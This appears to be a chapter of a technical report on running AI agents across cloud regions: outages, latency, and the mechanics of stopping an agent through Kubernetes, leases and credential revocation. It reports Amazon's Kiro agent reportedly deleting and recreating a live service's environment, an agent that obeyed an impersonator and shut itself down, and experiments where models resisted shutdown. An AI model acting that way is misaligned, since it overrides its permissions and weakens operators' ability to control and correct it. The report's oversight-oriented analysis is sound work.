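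Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected more systematic data for *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*. They compiled and published outage and recovery records for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. Public records like these cover several companies, but providers' internal records can explain more about causes.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's model-serving systems from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it, and about 20% began with infrastructure problems such as faulty machines. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which also covers Microsoft, instead found that infrastructure was the main cause. The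 results may differ partly because the researchers categorized incidents differently. Ranganathan and colleagues count timeouts and exhausted resources as engine failures, but another team could reasonably call some of those infrastructure problems.

About 96% of the incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' data affected only one endpoint, the address to which customers send requests for a particular deployment of a model. A second endpoint would therefore have been a good substitute most of the time. But if the other 4% of incidents also accounted for 4% of the downtime of two endpoints that are each down 0.5% of the time, both would be down together for about two hours a year, compared with 13 minutes if they failed independently. The true share could be larger, because the study includes only incidents at the third level of Microsoft's severity scale and a variant of that level. It doesn't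 include any outages at the two more severe levels, which might well affect more endpoints.

One such wide failure occurred in March 2026, when Microsoft updated the settings for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its Azure cloud. The update turned on features that the installed inference engine didn't support. Microsoft released it in stages, but the early stages included too few copies of the model to expose the fault. Customers in seven regions on four continents had errors for about 20 hours, which is almost half the downtime that 99.5% availability allows in a year.

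Many of the errors also had a misleading code, HTTP 400, which normally means that the customer's request was at fault. This delayed Microsoft's response. A harness that follows this convention might treat such an error as its own mistake and never try another provider. During the repair, routing software with incomplete data sent too much traffic to a few regions, so some customers got more errors even though other regions could have served them.

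A company with agents in Britain and Sweden would have had trouble in both places if they all used GPT-5.2. Azure's other GPT models kept working, so switching models would have helped more than switching between those regions. Switching models within one provider doesn't always work, though. The technology site Notebookcheck (2026) notes that several Claude models had errors at the same time in late August 2026, and argues that two subscriptions protect a customer only if they depend on different underlying systems. It suggests a small model on the customer's own hardware as a further backup, which would be lower in quality but work without an internet connection.

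Agents can also lose their sandboxes while the model keeps working. In February 2026, Microsoft mistakenly blocked access to files that virtual machines needed during setup. GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent, which depends on such machines, failed in all regions while jobs waited for a machine to run on. Microsoft's recovery work then caused another service, which gives programs their identities, to fail in two regions.

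A company that switches hosts has to test the new one, even if the model is the same. For models whose weights are public, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts differed materially in speed, how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. A harness that depends on one host's error codes may mishandle failures at another.

### Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

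Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If the purchasing agent's model misreads a certain kind of price table in Ireland, it will tend to misread the same kind in Virginia. Moving the request to another machine can prevent an outage but does not make this error less likely.

Random token selection makes the copies differ a little, so running several and taking a majority vote removes some errors. Suppose the model gets the price wrong on 5% of product pages. If three copies erred independently, at least two would be wrong on only 0.7% of pages. But if 4% of pages have a layout that misleads the model every time, and only the remaining errors are due to chance, voting removes nearly all the chance errors and none of the layout errors. The majority is still wrong on about 4% of pages, so the company pays for three model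 calls per page to eliminate about a fifth of the mistakes.

The same weakness affects checks by a separate agent. If the company's invoice auditor uses the same model as the buyer, it may accept the price that the buyer misread. A hidden instruction that manipulates one is also more likely to work on the other. A model from another developer should share fewer of the buyer's mistakes, though it will probably still share some, because developers train on much of the same public text.

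Ordinary code can provide a more independent check. Suppose the model relies on an expired offer that lists lamps at $36 each, when they now cost $55. The harness can read the supplier's final total before it releases the payment. Twenty lamps would come to $1,100, which is over the employee's $800 limit, so the harness blocks the order. This check doesn't depend on the model's reading of the product page, so the model's mistake doesn't affect it. However, it wouldn't detect an order for the wrong kind of lamp.

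### The Kiro incident

Agents can also cause cloud outages. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had been down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. The newspaper's sources said Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the service's environment. Employees told the newspaper that this was one of at least two recent disruptions involving AI tools, and one senior employee called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

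Amazon disputed this account in a public reply. It attributed the interruption to user error, saying that access controls had given an engineer broader permissions than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their AWS spending, in a single region. Amazon denied that a second AWS incident had occurred and said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

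The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened in December. Amazon is right that software without any AI can do this kind of damage. In February 2026, an ordinary clean-up program at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses before engineers stopped it. But excessive permissions only made the December deletion possible. According to the employees, the agent chose to carry it out and didn't need anyone's approval.

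The purchasing company would face a similar risk if a coding agent maintained its harness in both regions. An agent with permission to delete either copy could delete both within minutes for the same mistaken reason. The company could limit the agent's credential to one region at a time and require an employee to confirm that the first region works before issuing a credential for the other.

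## How placement affects latency

A second region can keep the purchasing agent working through an outage, but it may also put parts of the agent thousands of kilometres apart. That distance can add latency, the delay between a request and its result. Users mostly care about when the whole task is finished. Because a task takes many steps, delays too short to notice in one step can add up.

### Adding up the time for a task

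The time an agent needs for a task has five parts:

- start-up (*S*), when the harness and sandbox get ready
- waiting (*W*), for instance for an employee's approval
- model response (*m* per step)
- tool execution (*u* per step)
- network travel (*k* round trips between regions per step, each taking *r*)

If the task has *N* steps, one after another, the total is

*T* = *S* + *W* + *N*(*m* + *u* + *kr*)

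Suppose the lamp purchase takes 40 steps, each with 3 seconds of model time and 2 seconds of tool time. Leaving out start-up and waiting, it takes 40 × 5 = 200 seconds when all the parts are close together. Now suppose the harness is in a different region from both the model and the sandbox. Each step then needs two cross-region trips of 0.15 seconds each, which add 40 × 2 × 0.15 = 12 seconds in total. The purchase now takes 212 seconds, which is 6% longer.

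These numbers are realistic. Microsoft published measurements in June 2025 showing a median round trip of 147 milliseconds between its UK South and West US regions, and about 74 milliseconds between Ireland and Virginia. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models on five benchmarks, and most setups averaged 12 to 62 turns per task. One run reached 786 turns, on a benchmark where 95% of that model's file edits failed. At 147 milliseconds each, two round trips per turn would add almost four minutes to such a run, though the failed edits would waste far more time.

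The formula assumes that steps don't overlap, which is roughly true of agents. *SPORK* (2026) reports that only 15–25% of tool calls in two benchmarks could run in parallel with the previous call. It also shows that average tool times can be misleading. On a web-browsing benchmark, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. One such call would delay the purchase more than all 80 cross-region trips combined.

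How an agent's time is split between the model and tools depends on the task. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports that tools took 13–48% of the total time and the harness up to 9%. Start-up can take longer than the tools, as it did in the coding runs that Zheng and colleagues measured.

Waiting can take more time than everything else in a session. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35,037 sessions from one day's use of a commercial coding agent. The median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. If an employee takes five minutes to approve the lamps, that wait is longer than all 40 steps together, and the choice of region won't shorten it.

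### Distance to the model

*GORGO* (Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh, 2026) divides the wait for a model's first token into network travel, queueing and prompt processing. Crossing regions typically adds at most 200 milliseconds, according to *SkyWalker* (2025). For comparison, a small model on a modest graphics processor takes about 300 milliseconds to process a prompt of only 512 tokens.

An agent's prompts grow long because each one includes the history of the task. Model servers therefore cache their work on text they have already processed. If 90% of a 100,000-token prompt is in the cache, the model has to process only the other 10,000 tokens, so a nearby server without the cache may respond later than a distant one that has it.

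Toniolo and colleagues built software that weighs all three delays when it chooses a server, and tested it with servers in Virginia, Frankfurt and Seoul. Compared with a simple rule that keeps each session on one server, it cut the 95th-percentile wait for the first token by 6.9–15.5%. In another run, the software tuned itself only for fast first tokens and ended up sending every request to the nearest server. First tokens arrived sooner, but the slowest complete responses took longer because all the requests shared one machine. For an agent, the slower complete responses matter more, since the harness can't run a tool call until it has the whole call.

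### Closeness to data and closeness to the user

Distance matters much more when the agent's code queries a database. Suppose each of the 40 steps makes 200 database queries, one after another, and distance adds 0.15 seconds to each query. The total delay is 40 × 200 × 0.15 = 1,200 seconds, and the purchase takes more than 23 minutes.

Cloudflare's *Placement*, a guide to choosing where code runs, gives typical query times of 20–30 milliseconds before moving code close to its database and 1–3 milliseconds after. The agent's 8,000 queries take 16 seconds at 2 milliseconds each and 200 seconds at 25 milliseconds each, so even a moderately distant database would double the length of the purchase.

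By comparison, moving the agent away from the employee adds only about 0.15 seconds to the whole task, because the employee sends one request and gets one result. For an agent that makes many queries, being close to the data therefore reduces latency more than being close to the user.

Ordinary web applications can also respond faster when their code runs near the database instead of near the user. Cloudflare's *Smart Placement speeds up applications by moving code close to your backend* describes a user in Sydney whose request needs three round trips to a database in Frankfurt. Microsoft measured a round trip between its regions in those areas at 247 milliseconds. At that speed, the three trips would take about 0.74 seconds if the code ran in Sydney. Running the code in Frankfurt would leave only one long round trip, between the user and the code, which would take about 0.25 seconds.

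If the company can't move the agent, it can reduce the number of trips. A small program next to the database could run all 200 queries and return one combined result, which would cut the travel time from 1,200 seconds to 6.

The amount of data sent also affects latency, even over short distances. Chang and colleagues tested a system that answers questions from stored documents, with its parts on separate servers in one cluster. Under load, the network took 67.5% of the time. Putting the search database on the same server as the model that prepares documents for searching made the system 2.8 times as fast under light load and 4.5 times as fast under heavy load. These two parts exchange unusually large amounts of data, so the purchasing agent would probably gain less from a similar change.

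Voice agents are an exception to putting data first. A caller waits for a reply after every remark and notices a gap of a few tenths of a second, so the network delay between the agent and the caller matters for every reply. Trading is also an exception, because a rival's order can arrive milliseconds earlier and get the better price. The program that sends the orders should be close to the exchange, wherever the trader is. A model that takes 3 seconds to respond is too slow to choose each order, but it could set the rules that a faster program follows.

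### Faster models and more processors

The company could also try to save time by paying for a faster model or more processor cores. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how much each helps, using seven benchmarks that cover answering questions from a stored collection of documents, searching the web, and coding. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, ran at Google, and the tools ran in containers on a rented machine with 24 virtual processors.

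The researchers recorded the model's responses once and replayed them in later tests, so that the model's random variation wouldn't affect the comparison. The tool calls still ran for real. The researchers could then simulate a model two or three times slower by lengthening the recorded delays. They also varied the containers' allocation from two to eight cores. For these tests, they used one benchmark per task type and started a new task every two seconds.

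| Task | Speed-up from 2 to 8 cores, at normal model speed | Slowdown from a model three times slower, with 2 cores | The same slowdown, with 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 13 times | 1.01 times | 1.48 times |
| Web search | 1.04 times | About 1.7 times | About 1.7 times |
| Coding | 1.88 times | 1.50 times | 2.59 times |

The time to answer document questions depended on the processors because searching the collection takes a lot of local computation. Tools took 62% of the time on these tasks even when they ran one at a time. Web search agents spent most of their time waiting for the model and websites, so extra cores hardly helped.

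In coding, the effect of model speed depended on the number of processor cores. A model three times as fast would make the coding agents 2.59 times as fast with eight cores but only 1.5 times as fast with two. With two cores, a slow model spread out the tool calls, so fewer of them competed for the processors at once.

Choi and colleagues then gave the document agents some of the web search agents' cores and limited how many document searches could run at once. With six cores in total, average latency across the three tasks fell by 32%, though web searches took 28% longer. The same kind of limit made coding agents 2.76 times slower. Adding cores doesn't fix every local bottleneck. One coding benchmark slowed down under load mainly because the disk had reached its maximum write speed.

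The study used one model and one machine, so the exact ratios won't carry over to other systems. It didn't test distance directly, but its results suggest that distance to the model matters little. Adding a 0.15-second trip to a 3-second model call makes the call 5% longer. If tripling the model's response time makes web searches take 1.7 times as long, a 5% increase should lengthen them by less than 2%. The purchasing agent spends much of its time on suppliers' websites and probably behaves like the web search agents, so neither a closer model nor more cores would speed it up much.

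When tools limit an agent's speed, latency depends on the type of processor and the other workloads sharing the machine, as well as the number of cores. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that a single agent's tool time depended most on the processor's clock speed. Chang and colleagues ran the same software installation in eight sandboxes at once. The installation took 54 seconds when each sandbox had 16 processors to itself and 66 seconds when all eight shared the same 128.

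### The price of a faster start

Cloudflare says a stopped container often takes one to three seconds to start, depending partly on its image size. If the purchasing agent starts one container per purchase, a two-second start is only 1% of the total purchase time. At that rate, starting a new container for each of the 40 steps would take 80 seconds.

A pool like Agent Sandbox's avoids most of this delay. Google's version can provide 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, according to Royal and Hockin. But the company pays for the idle containers. At Anthropic's estimate of $0.05 an hour for a minimal container, ten idle containers cost $12 a day. If the company makes 100 purchases a day, it pays 12 cents per purchase to save about two seconds.

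Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is waiting. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Google Cloud distinguishes three kinds of agent. Coding assistants that respond to a developer in real time need to start in under a second, background agents can take a few seconds, and scheduled research agents can wait much longer if that saves money. The purchasing agent belongs in one of the two slower groups.

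Cloudflare loads container images in advance at no charge to customers, but only in a limited number of locations. To start a container quickly, it may therefore choose a location farther from the user. This could make an agent that runs many queries slower overall. If the container is far enough from the database that each query takes 0.15 seconds, 200 queries in the agent's first step take 30 seconds, far more than the two seconds saved by the quick start.

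A system can hide the delay of preparing a container or sandbox by doing it while the model runs. Anthropic's redesigned service lets the model begin before the container is ready. Chang and colleagues moved a coding agent's sandbox out of memory during long model calls and restored it before the next tool call. This cut average memory use by more than three quarters and raised latency by at most 0.5%.

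### Consistency and latency

Copying data between regions also takes time. With synchronous copying, as in DynamoDB's strong mode, a program has to wait until enough regions have stored its write. Asynchronous copying, DynamoDB's default, avoids this wait.

The CAP theorem covers only network partitions. An extension called PACELC also covers the rest of the time (the "else" in its name), when a system must still choose between low latency (L) and consistency (C).

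Cosmos DB is Microsoft's database for applications that run in several regions. In its strongest consistency mode, according to Microsoft, 99th-percentile write latency is two round trips between the two regions that are farthest apart, plus 10 milliseconds. Between Ireland and Virginia, where a round trip takes 74 milliseconds, that is 158 milliseconds. In the weaker modes, it is under 10 milliseconds regardless of distance.

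Suppose the purchasing agent's harness writes to the session log before and after every tool call. Its 80 writes would take up to about 13 seconds with synchronous copying and less than one second without it. The longer time is acceptable for a purchase that takes over three minutes. Software that made thousands of writes one after another would have the same problem as the agent with the distant database.

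In return for the delay, the company loses no confirmed writes if a region fails. Microsoft warns that the weaker modes, in their usual settings, may lose up to 15 minutes of recent changes. If the company makes 100 purchases in an eight-hour day, it could lose the records of about three orders, which the copy in Virginia might then place again.

The strong mode also allows writes in only one region, and Microsoft blocks it by default when regions are more than 5,000 miles apart. It can make an agent in two regions less available, because Cosmos DB can continue without an unresponsive region only if the account has at least three regions.

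The company could use synchronous copying only for its record of orders, writing once before each order and once after, which would add about 0.3 seconds to a purchase. The rest of the session log could use asynchronous copying, since losing a few lamp searches does little harm. In Cosmos DB this would take two accounts, because the setting for writes applies to a whole account.

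## What it takes to stop an agent

The retries, restarts and spare copies that carry the purchasing agent through failures also make it harder to stop. Suppose that at 8:59 on a Monday an employee discovers that the agent has been buying from a fraudulent supplier. Three pieces of work are open:

- An order for twenty lamps left the company's proxy a second ago and hasn't reached the supplier yet.
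- A scheduled job will start a new run of the agent at 9:00 to order the week's printer paper.
- Last Friday the agent delegated the purchase of ten office chairs to another agent. A sourcing firm runs that agent, which will pay for the chairs and then invoice the company.

The employee wants to "stop the agent", which could mean at least five things.

### Pausing, killing, revoking, draining and a full stop

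Pausing suspends the agent's processes but keeps their state so that they can continue later. On Linux, an administrator can pause a whole container by freezing its control group. The name of the "Stop" command in Azure's sandbox service can be misleading, because the command pauses the computation and keeps the disk, and the customer can resume the sandbox afterwards. According to Agent Sandbox's *Documentation*, a paused sandbox resumes automatically when a network connection comes in, so a message from another program could resume an agent that an employee had paused on purpose.

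Killing an agent ends its processes and discards whatever they held in memory. Revoking its credentials leaves it running but removes its means of acting. The model can go on choosing lamps, but the proxy no longer pays for them. Draining lets the agent finish the work it has started and gives it nothing new. An agent is fully stopped only when it takes no new actions, the company has cancelled its pending and delegated work, and nothing will restart it.

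| Method | Lamp order on its way | Paper order due at 9:00 | Chairs delegated to another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the container | Goes through, but the agent can't record it until it resumes | Starts in a new container | Purchase continues |
| Killing the container's processes | Goes through, and nothing records the reply | Starts in a new container | Purchase continues |
| Revoking the payment credential | Goes through, because the credential went with it | Starts, but can't pay | Purchase continues, because the sourcing firm pays |
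| Draining | Goes through, and the agent records it | Starts, unless the company also suspends the schedule | The agent waits for the result |
| Full stop | The company cancels the order or records it | The company removes the schedule | The sourcing firm confirms that it has cancelled the purchase |

None of the first four methods prevents the lamp order or cancels the chairs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, argues that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them.

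With a minute left, the employee should suspend the schedule first and then revoke the payment credential, so that any copy that restarts can't buy anything. Cancelling the lamp and chair orders can wait a few minutes. The company will need to log in to the supplier's site to do it, so it shouldn't revoke every credential at once.

Delegated work would be easier to stop if the second agent's authority depended on the first one's. Tallam (2026) proposes such a design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. An agent at the end of a chain of delegation can do only what everyone in the chain may do, and permissions can expire. If the company's permission lapsed, the second agent's would lapse too. Tallam tested the part of the software that makes these decisions, but not a full system with live agents. The design also works only where something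 checks the whole chain before an action goes ahead, but the sourcing firm's bank would presumably check only that the firm had authorised the payment.

Tallam lists six ways to intervene in an agent's work: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Narrowing is the most useful addition here because it removes only some of an agent's permissions. The purchasing agent could lose its permission to buy but still read suppliers' order lists, which would help the employee find out what it had bought.

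### How Kubernetes ends a container

If the agent's harness runs on Kubernetes, the employee might delete its pod. By default, as Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes, the deletion then proceeds as follows:

1. The control plane marks the pod as terminating and sets a deadline 30 seconds away, called the grace period.
2. The kubelet, a program that manages the containers on each machine, sees the mark. If the developer has supplied a clean-up command, the kubelet runs it.
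3. The container software sends the main process in each container a TERM signal, which asks it to shut down.
4. If any process is still running at the deadline, the container software sends it a KILL signal.
5. Kubernetes removes the pod from its records.

A program's developer chooses how it responds to TERM. A well-written harness would do a short drain, making no new tool calls, waiting for the supplier's reply about the lamps and writing the order number to the session log. A harness that ignores TERM keeps working for the rest of the 30 seconds, which is long enough to send another order. Linux doesn't let a program catch or ignore KILL.

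Kubernetes' 30-second grace period is long enough for most tool calls. In the coding runs that Zheng and colleagues measured, shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average, and calls that handed work to a sub-agent took about 18 seconds. The slowest web-browsing calls in *SPORK* took over a minute, though, so Kubernetes could kill an agent in the middle of one during a shutdown. The company can set a longer grace period, but a misbehaving agent would then have longer to act. The wait can also exceed the set time, because the grace period starts over if the kubelet restarts during it.

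### Why a deleted agent comes back

Kubernetes restarts programs at two levels, and an employee who wants the agent to stay off has to deal with both.

Suppose the employee logs in to the machine and kills only the harness process. The pod still exists, and its restart policy is "Always" unless someone has changed it. Under that policy, the kubelet restarts the container even if the harness exited normally. It keeps doing so for as long as the harness keeps exiting, but waits 10 seconds before a restart, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes.

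Deleting the pod bypasses the restart policy but not the controller above it, called a ReplicaSet, which keeps a chosen number of identical pods running. According to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, the controller replaces pods that are "deleted or terminated for any reason". The operator has asked for one copy of the agent, and deleting the pod doesn't change that request, so the controller creates another. Kubernetes calls this self-healing.

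To keep the agent off, the employee has to set the desired number of copies to zero or delete the controller. If another object, a Deployment, manages the ReplicaSet, as is usually the case, the employee has to make the change there. The employee should also check which deletion option is used, because one option deletes the ReplicaSet but leaves its pods running, and the agent with them.

Deleting only the pod can briefly leave the company with two purchasing agents. The controller stops counting a pod as soon as it begins to terminate, so the replacement can start while the old harness still has most of its 30 seconds left. The overlap lasts longer if an engineer removes a pod's labels to take it out of service and study it. The ReplicaSet no longer counts that pod and starts another, while the original keeps running.

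Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes extension for agents, replaces pods less readily. By default, it only reports that a sandbox's pod has failed, and an operator who wants a replacement has to choose the "Recreate" setting. But Kubernetes' restart policy still applies inside the pod, and Agent Sandbox's documentation warns that this can create "zombie sandboxes". When an agent finishes its task and exits, the kubelet restarts it, so the clean-up timer that should start at the end of the task never does.

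Setting the ReplicaSet to zero doesn't stop the Monday paper order, because a different controller, a CronJob, starts it. The employee can suspend the CronJob, but according to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, this doesn't affect jobs that have already started. Suspending it at 8:59 prevents the order, but at 9:01 the employee would also have to find and stop the running job.

If a suspended CronJob has no deadline for late starts, lifting the suspension immediately starts a run that it missed. For example, if the company finishes its investigation and lifts the suspension on Thursday afternoon, the agent will then order Monday's paper, which an employee may already have bought on Tuesday. With a one-hour starting deadline, Kubernetes would skip the missed run and wait for the next Monday.

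### A machine that the control plane can't reach

So far the kubelet has received its instructions. Now suppose that the machine running the agent loses its connection to the control plane.

Kubernetes machines regularly renew a lease to show that they are working. By default, the control plane marks a machine's state as unknown after 40 seconds without a renewal and, as Kubernetes' *Nodes* explains, waits another five minutes before trying to remove its pods. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* explains that when a minority of a zone's machines are cut off on Amazon's hosted version, Kubernetes starts replacement pods on healthy machines after 5 minutes and 40 seconds and lists the old ones as "Terminating". The old pods keep running until their machine reconnects, because the kubelet that should end them hasn't received the instruction.

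A machine that has lost contact with the control plane may still have internet access. The old copy of the purchasing agent can then call the model, pass orders to the proxy and buy lamps, while the employee's screen lists it as "Terminating" and a second copy starts work elsewhere.

If every machine in the cluster looks unreachable, the control plane treats this as a connection fault and evicts nothing. This keeps a false alarm from causing every program in the cluster to be evicted, but it also means that Kubernetes will not stop the agent on its own.

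An impatient employee might force the deletion. Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation from the machine, and warns that the container may continue to run indefinitely. The employee can no longer see the pod in the list, even if it is still running. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* describes a further danger for pods with fixed identities. Forcing the deletion frees the old pod's name, so the controller can create a second pod with the same identity while the first is still running, and the two may damage each other's data. Kubernetes recommends waiting for the connection to return, or deleting the machine's record after confirming that the machine is dead.

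Someone with physical access to a disconnected machine has a better option, which is to switch it off and on again. This would stop the agent even when the control plane couldn't. AWS notes that after such a restart, the machine's pods stay off until it reconnects, because the kubelet has to get its list of pods from the control plane. The company should remove the agent's controller before the connection returns, or the agent may start again.

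### Why a stop can't be confirmed across a partition

This problem isn't peculiar to Kubernetes. Suppose the company sends a stop command from Virginia to the agent's copy in Ireland and gets no reply. There are at least two possibilities:

- The command arrived, the agent stopped, and the network lost its confirmation.
- The network lost the command, and the agent is still buying.

The company receives no messages in either case, so it can't tell which one has happened, just as it can't tell whether a silent copy has crashed. Sending the command repeatedly makes it more likely to get through if the fault is intermittent, but doesn't help during a complete partition.

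The company may have other ways to find out whether the agent is still running, such as checking the supplier's order list, asking the card issuer for recent payments or phoning someone at the data centre. A new order would prove that it is running, but a lack of new orders is only weak evidence that it has stopped, since it might be comparing prices or waiting for the model.

The company can also act through a system it can still reach. If the card issuer is on the Virginia side of the break, the company can block the card. The copy in Ireland would keep running, but its payments would fail.

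### Two defaults

An agent can run until someone tells it to stop, or it can stop unless someone renews its permission to run. A lost message leaves the agent running under the first rule and stopped under the second.

Agent Sandbox uses the first rule by default, so a sandbox runs until someone deletes it. The operator can instead set a "shutdown time", after which the system deletes the container. Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* adds that the sandbox's record normally remains, marked as expired, so an operator can check later what happened. The shutdown time is a fixed deadline, but software could turn it into something like a lease by repeatedly postponing it.

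However, the control plane enforces this deadline, so the shutdown time would presumably pass without effect on a machine it can't reach. The leases that Kubernetes machines renew don't help either. When a lease expires, the control plane treats the machine as one that may have failed and starts a replacement, but the machine doesn't stop its own containers. An expiring permission works across a partition only if something on the agent's side checks it against a local clock and acts when it runs out.

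Suppose the purchasing agent has such a lease. It lasts 60 seconds, and the harness renews it every 20 seconds. The employee decides to stop the agent and switches off the renewals. The longest possible delay has three parts:

1. The harness may have renewed the lease a moment earlier, which leaves 60 seconds.
2. The clock on the agent's machine may run slow. Allow 1 second for this.
3. The harness may have started an action just before the lease expired. If the longest action takes 30 seconds, the agent finishes it 30 seconds later.

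Let *L* be the remaining lease, ε the clock error and *a* the longest action under way. The delay is then at most

*D* = *L* + ε + *a* = 60 + 1 + 30 = 91 seconds

The delay is usually shorter. With renewals every 20 seconds, the lease has 40 to 60 seconds left when the employee acts, and the agent may be idle when the lease expires.

A small change to the harness can remove the last 30 seconds. If the harness starts an action only when the lease has at least 30 seconds left, the action will finish before the lease expires, and the maximum falls to 61 seconds. This doesn't delay any actions while renewals are working, because the lease then always has at least 40 seconds left.

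The formula depends on the harness limiting its actions to 30 seconds. If the harness cuts off a slow order at that point, the company has another purchase with an unknown result. The limit could also fail if the machine pauses the harness between checking the lease and sending an order, which is a reason for the proxy to check the lease too. The formula covers when the agent acts, not when the effects arrive, so an order sent in time may still reach the supplier much later.

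Even so, a 91-second limit is much better than no limit. A compromised agent that places a $720 order every 200 seconds can place at most one more in that time. If there were no lease and the partition lasted long enough, the agent would spend $9,360 of its $10,000 monthly budget on 13 orders in about 43 minutes.

### The price of stopping by default

If the service that renews the leases fails, every agent that depends on it stops, even if the agent itself is working properly. Copies in different regions stop together if they use the same service, so the lease adds a common cause of failure, which the company may have used two regions to avoid.

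A longer lease lets the agents survive longer interruptions, but it also delays a deliberate stop by the same amount. The following figures assume the harness renews the lease after a third of its term and keeps retrying if a renewal fails.

| Lease term | Longest delay before the agent stops | Longest renewal outage that every agent is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute 31 seconds | About 40 seconds |
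| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 31 seconds | About 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 31 seconds | About 40 minutes |

The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 lasted almost three hours, longer than any of these leases. If the renewal service had kept its records in DynamoDB, every agent would have stopped. The purchasing agent is already down 66 hours a year, and a renewal service with 99.9% availability could add almost nine more.

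Recovery can also be slow, because a rush of renewals can overwhelm the service, as happened to AWS's launch system in that outage. A company with thousands of agents should have them retry at random intervals so they don't all return in the same second. It should also expect attackers to target the renewal service, since disabling it would halt the whole fleet.

The better default depends on whether an unwanted stop or an unwanted action does more harm. For office supplies, the lease seems clearly better, because late lamps are a nuisance, while an agent that nobody can stop may empty the budget. The decision is harder for a hospital's purchasing agent. It might have a longer lease, or lose only some of its powers when the lease expires. For instance, it could still place routine orders below a fixed amount and send the rest to an employee.

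Researchers have also proposed AI chips that would work only while they held an unexpired authorisation. On hardware enforcement, Perez cites Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of what is feasible. The idea still appears to be at the research stage.

Such a chip would be a blunt way to stop one purchasing agent, because the same chips serve many customers and withholding permission would stop other companies' agents too. The harness runs on ordinary processors, so it would still start the paper order at 9:00 on Monday and then receive an error when it called the model. If each authorisation lasted 30 days, a chip might also keep working for a month after someone decided to stop it. A shorter term would reduce the delay, but a failure of the authorising service would then halt the chips sooner. The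 proposals make more sense for restraining a party that controls many chips and might not obey an order to switch them off.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the accident the operator wanted to prevent. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in balance, and an abrupt halt may release them, so operators shut it down in a fixed order. Machine-safety standards distinguish cutting power immediately from bringing a machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power. Kubernetes' ordinary deletion resembles the controlled stop, because it allows a grace period for winding down before it sends KILL.

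Stopping an agent abruptly is most likely to cause harm when the agent is partway through a change. Suppose the purchasing agent is moving the paper order to a cheaper supplier. If the employee kills the agent after it cancels the old order but before it places the new one, the office runs out of paper. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases could leave some customers in neither. Developers can prevent much of this harm by putting the steps in a sequence that is safe to interrupt. For example, if the purchasing agent places the new order before it cancels the old one, the worst result is that the office gets too much paper.

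Killing an agent also destroys the state of its running programs, even if the session log survives elsewhere. In the fraud case, that state might help the company work out why the agent trusted the supplier. Pausing the container would preserve it, and once the company had revoked the payment credential, it would have little reason to rush to kill the agent.

Stopping the agent may also leave the harm in place. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the desalination plants that produce most of the country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which need days to recover, and people have no water in the meantime. A plan to stop such an agent has to include something that takes over its work.

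An abrupt stop does little harm as long as the purchasing agent logs each order before sending it. The company can give it 30 seconds to finish and then kill it. If the agent were transferring money to the fraudulent supplier every second, 30 seconds would be too long.

### Who is allowed to say stop

Someone who can stop the agent without permission can disrupt the company's purchasing, so the system has to check who sent the command. An agent that does this check itself may be easy to fool. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

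The company should therefore send the stop command to the harness or the control plane, from an account with permission to give it, rather than rely on a chat message that the model has to interpret. The system should record who gave the command. The stopping mechanism also needs protection against tampering. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely.

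Strict checks can also keep out people who have good reason to stop a machine. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. Washington's transit authority once faced a similar choice with its escalators. It didn't publicise the emergency buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. The authority put up prominent signs after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

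Sign-in systems can fail too, as AWS's did for some customers in October 2025. The company should have at least one way to stop the agent without the usual sign-in service, for example by using a separate emergency credential kept offline.

The company can require less proof for a stop that is easy to reverse. California's rules for oil refineries similarly let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The company could let any employee suspend the purchasing agent's spending for an hour, since a false alarm would only delay some orders. Deleting the agent or switching it back on could require one of a few named people.

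### Stopping without the agent's help

A company could tell the model to finish its work and shut down, and it would usually comply. But Perez reviews experiments in which some leading models resisted being shut down in artificial situations. These experiments don't show how common such resistance is in ordinary use.

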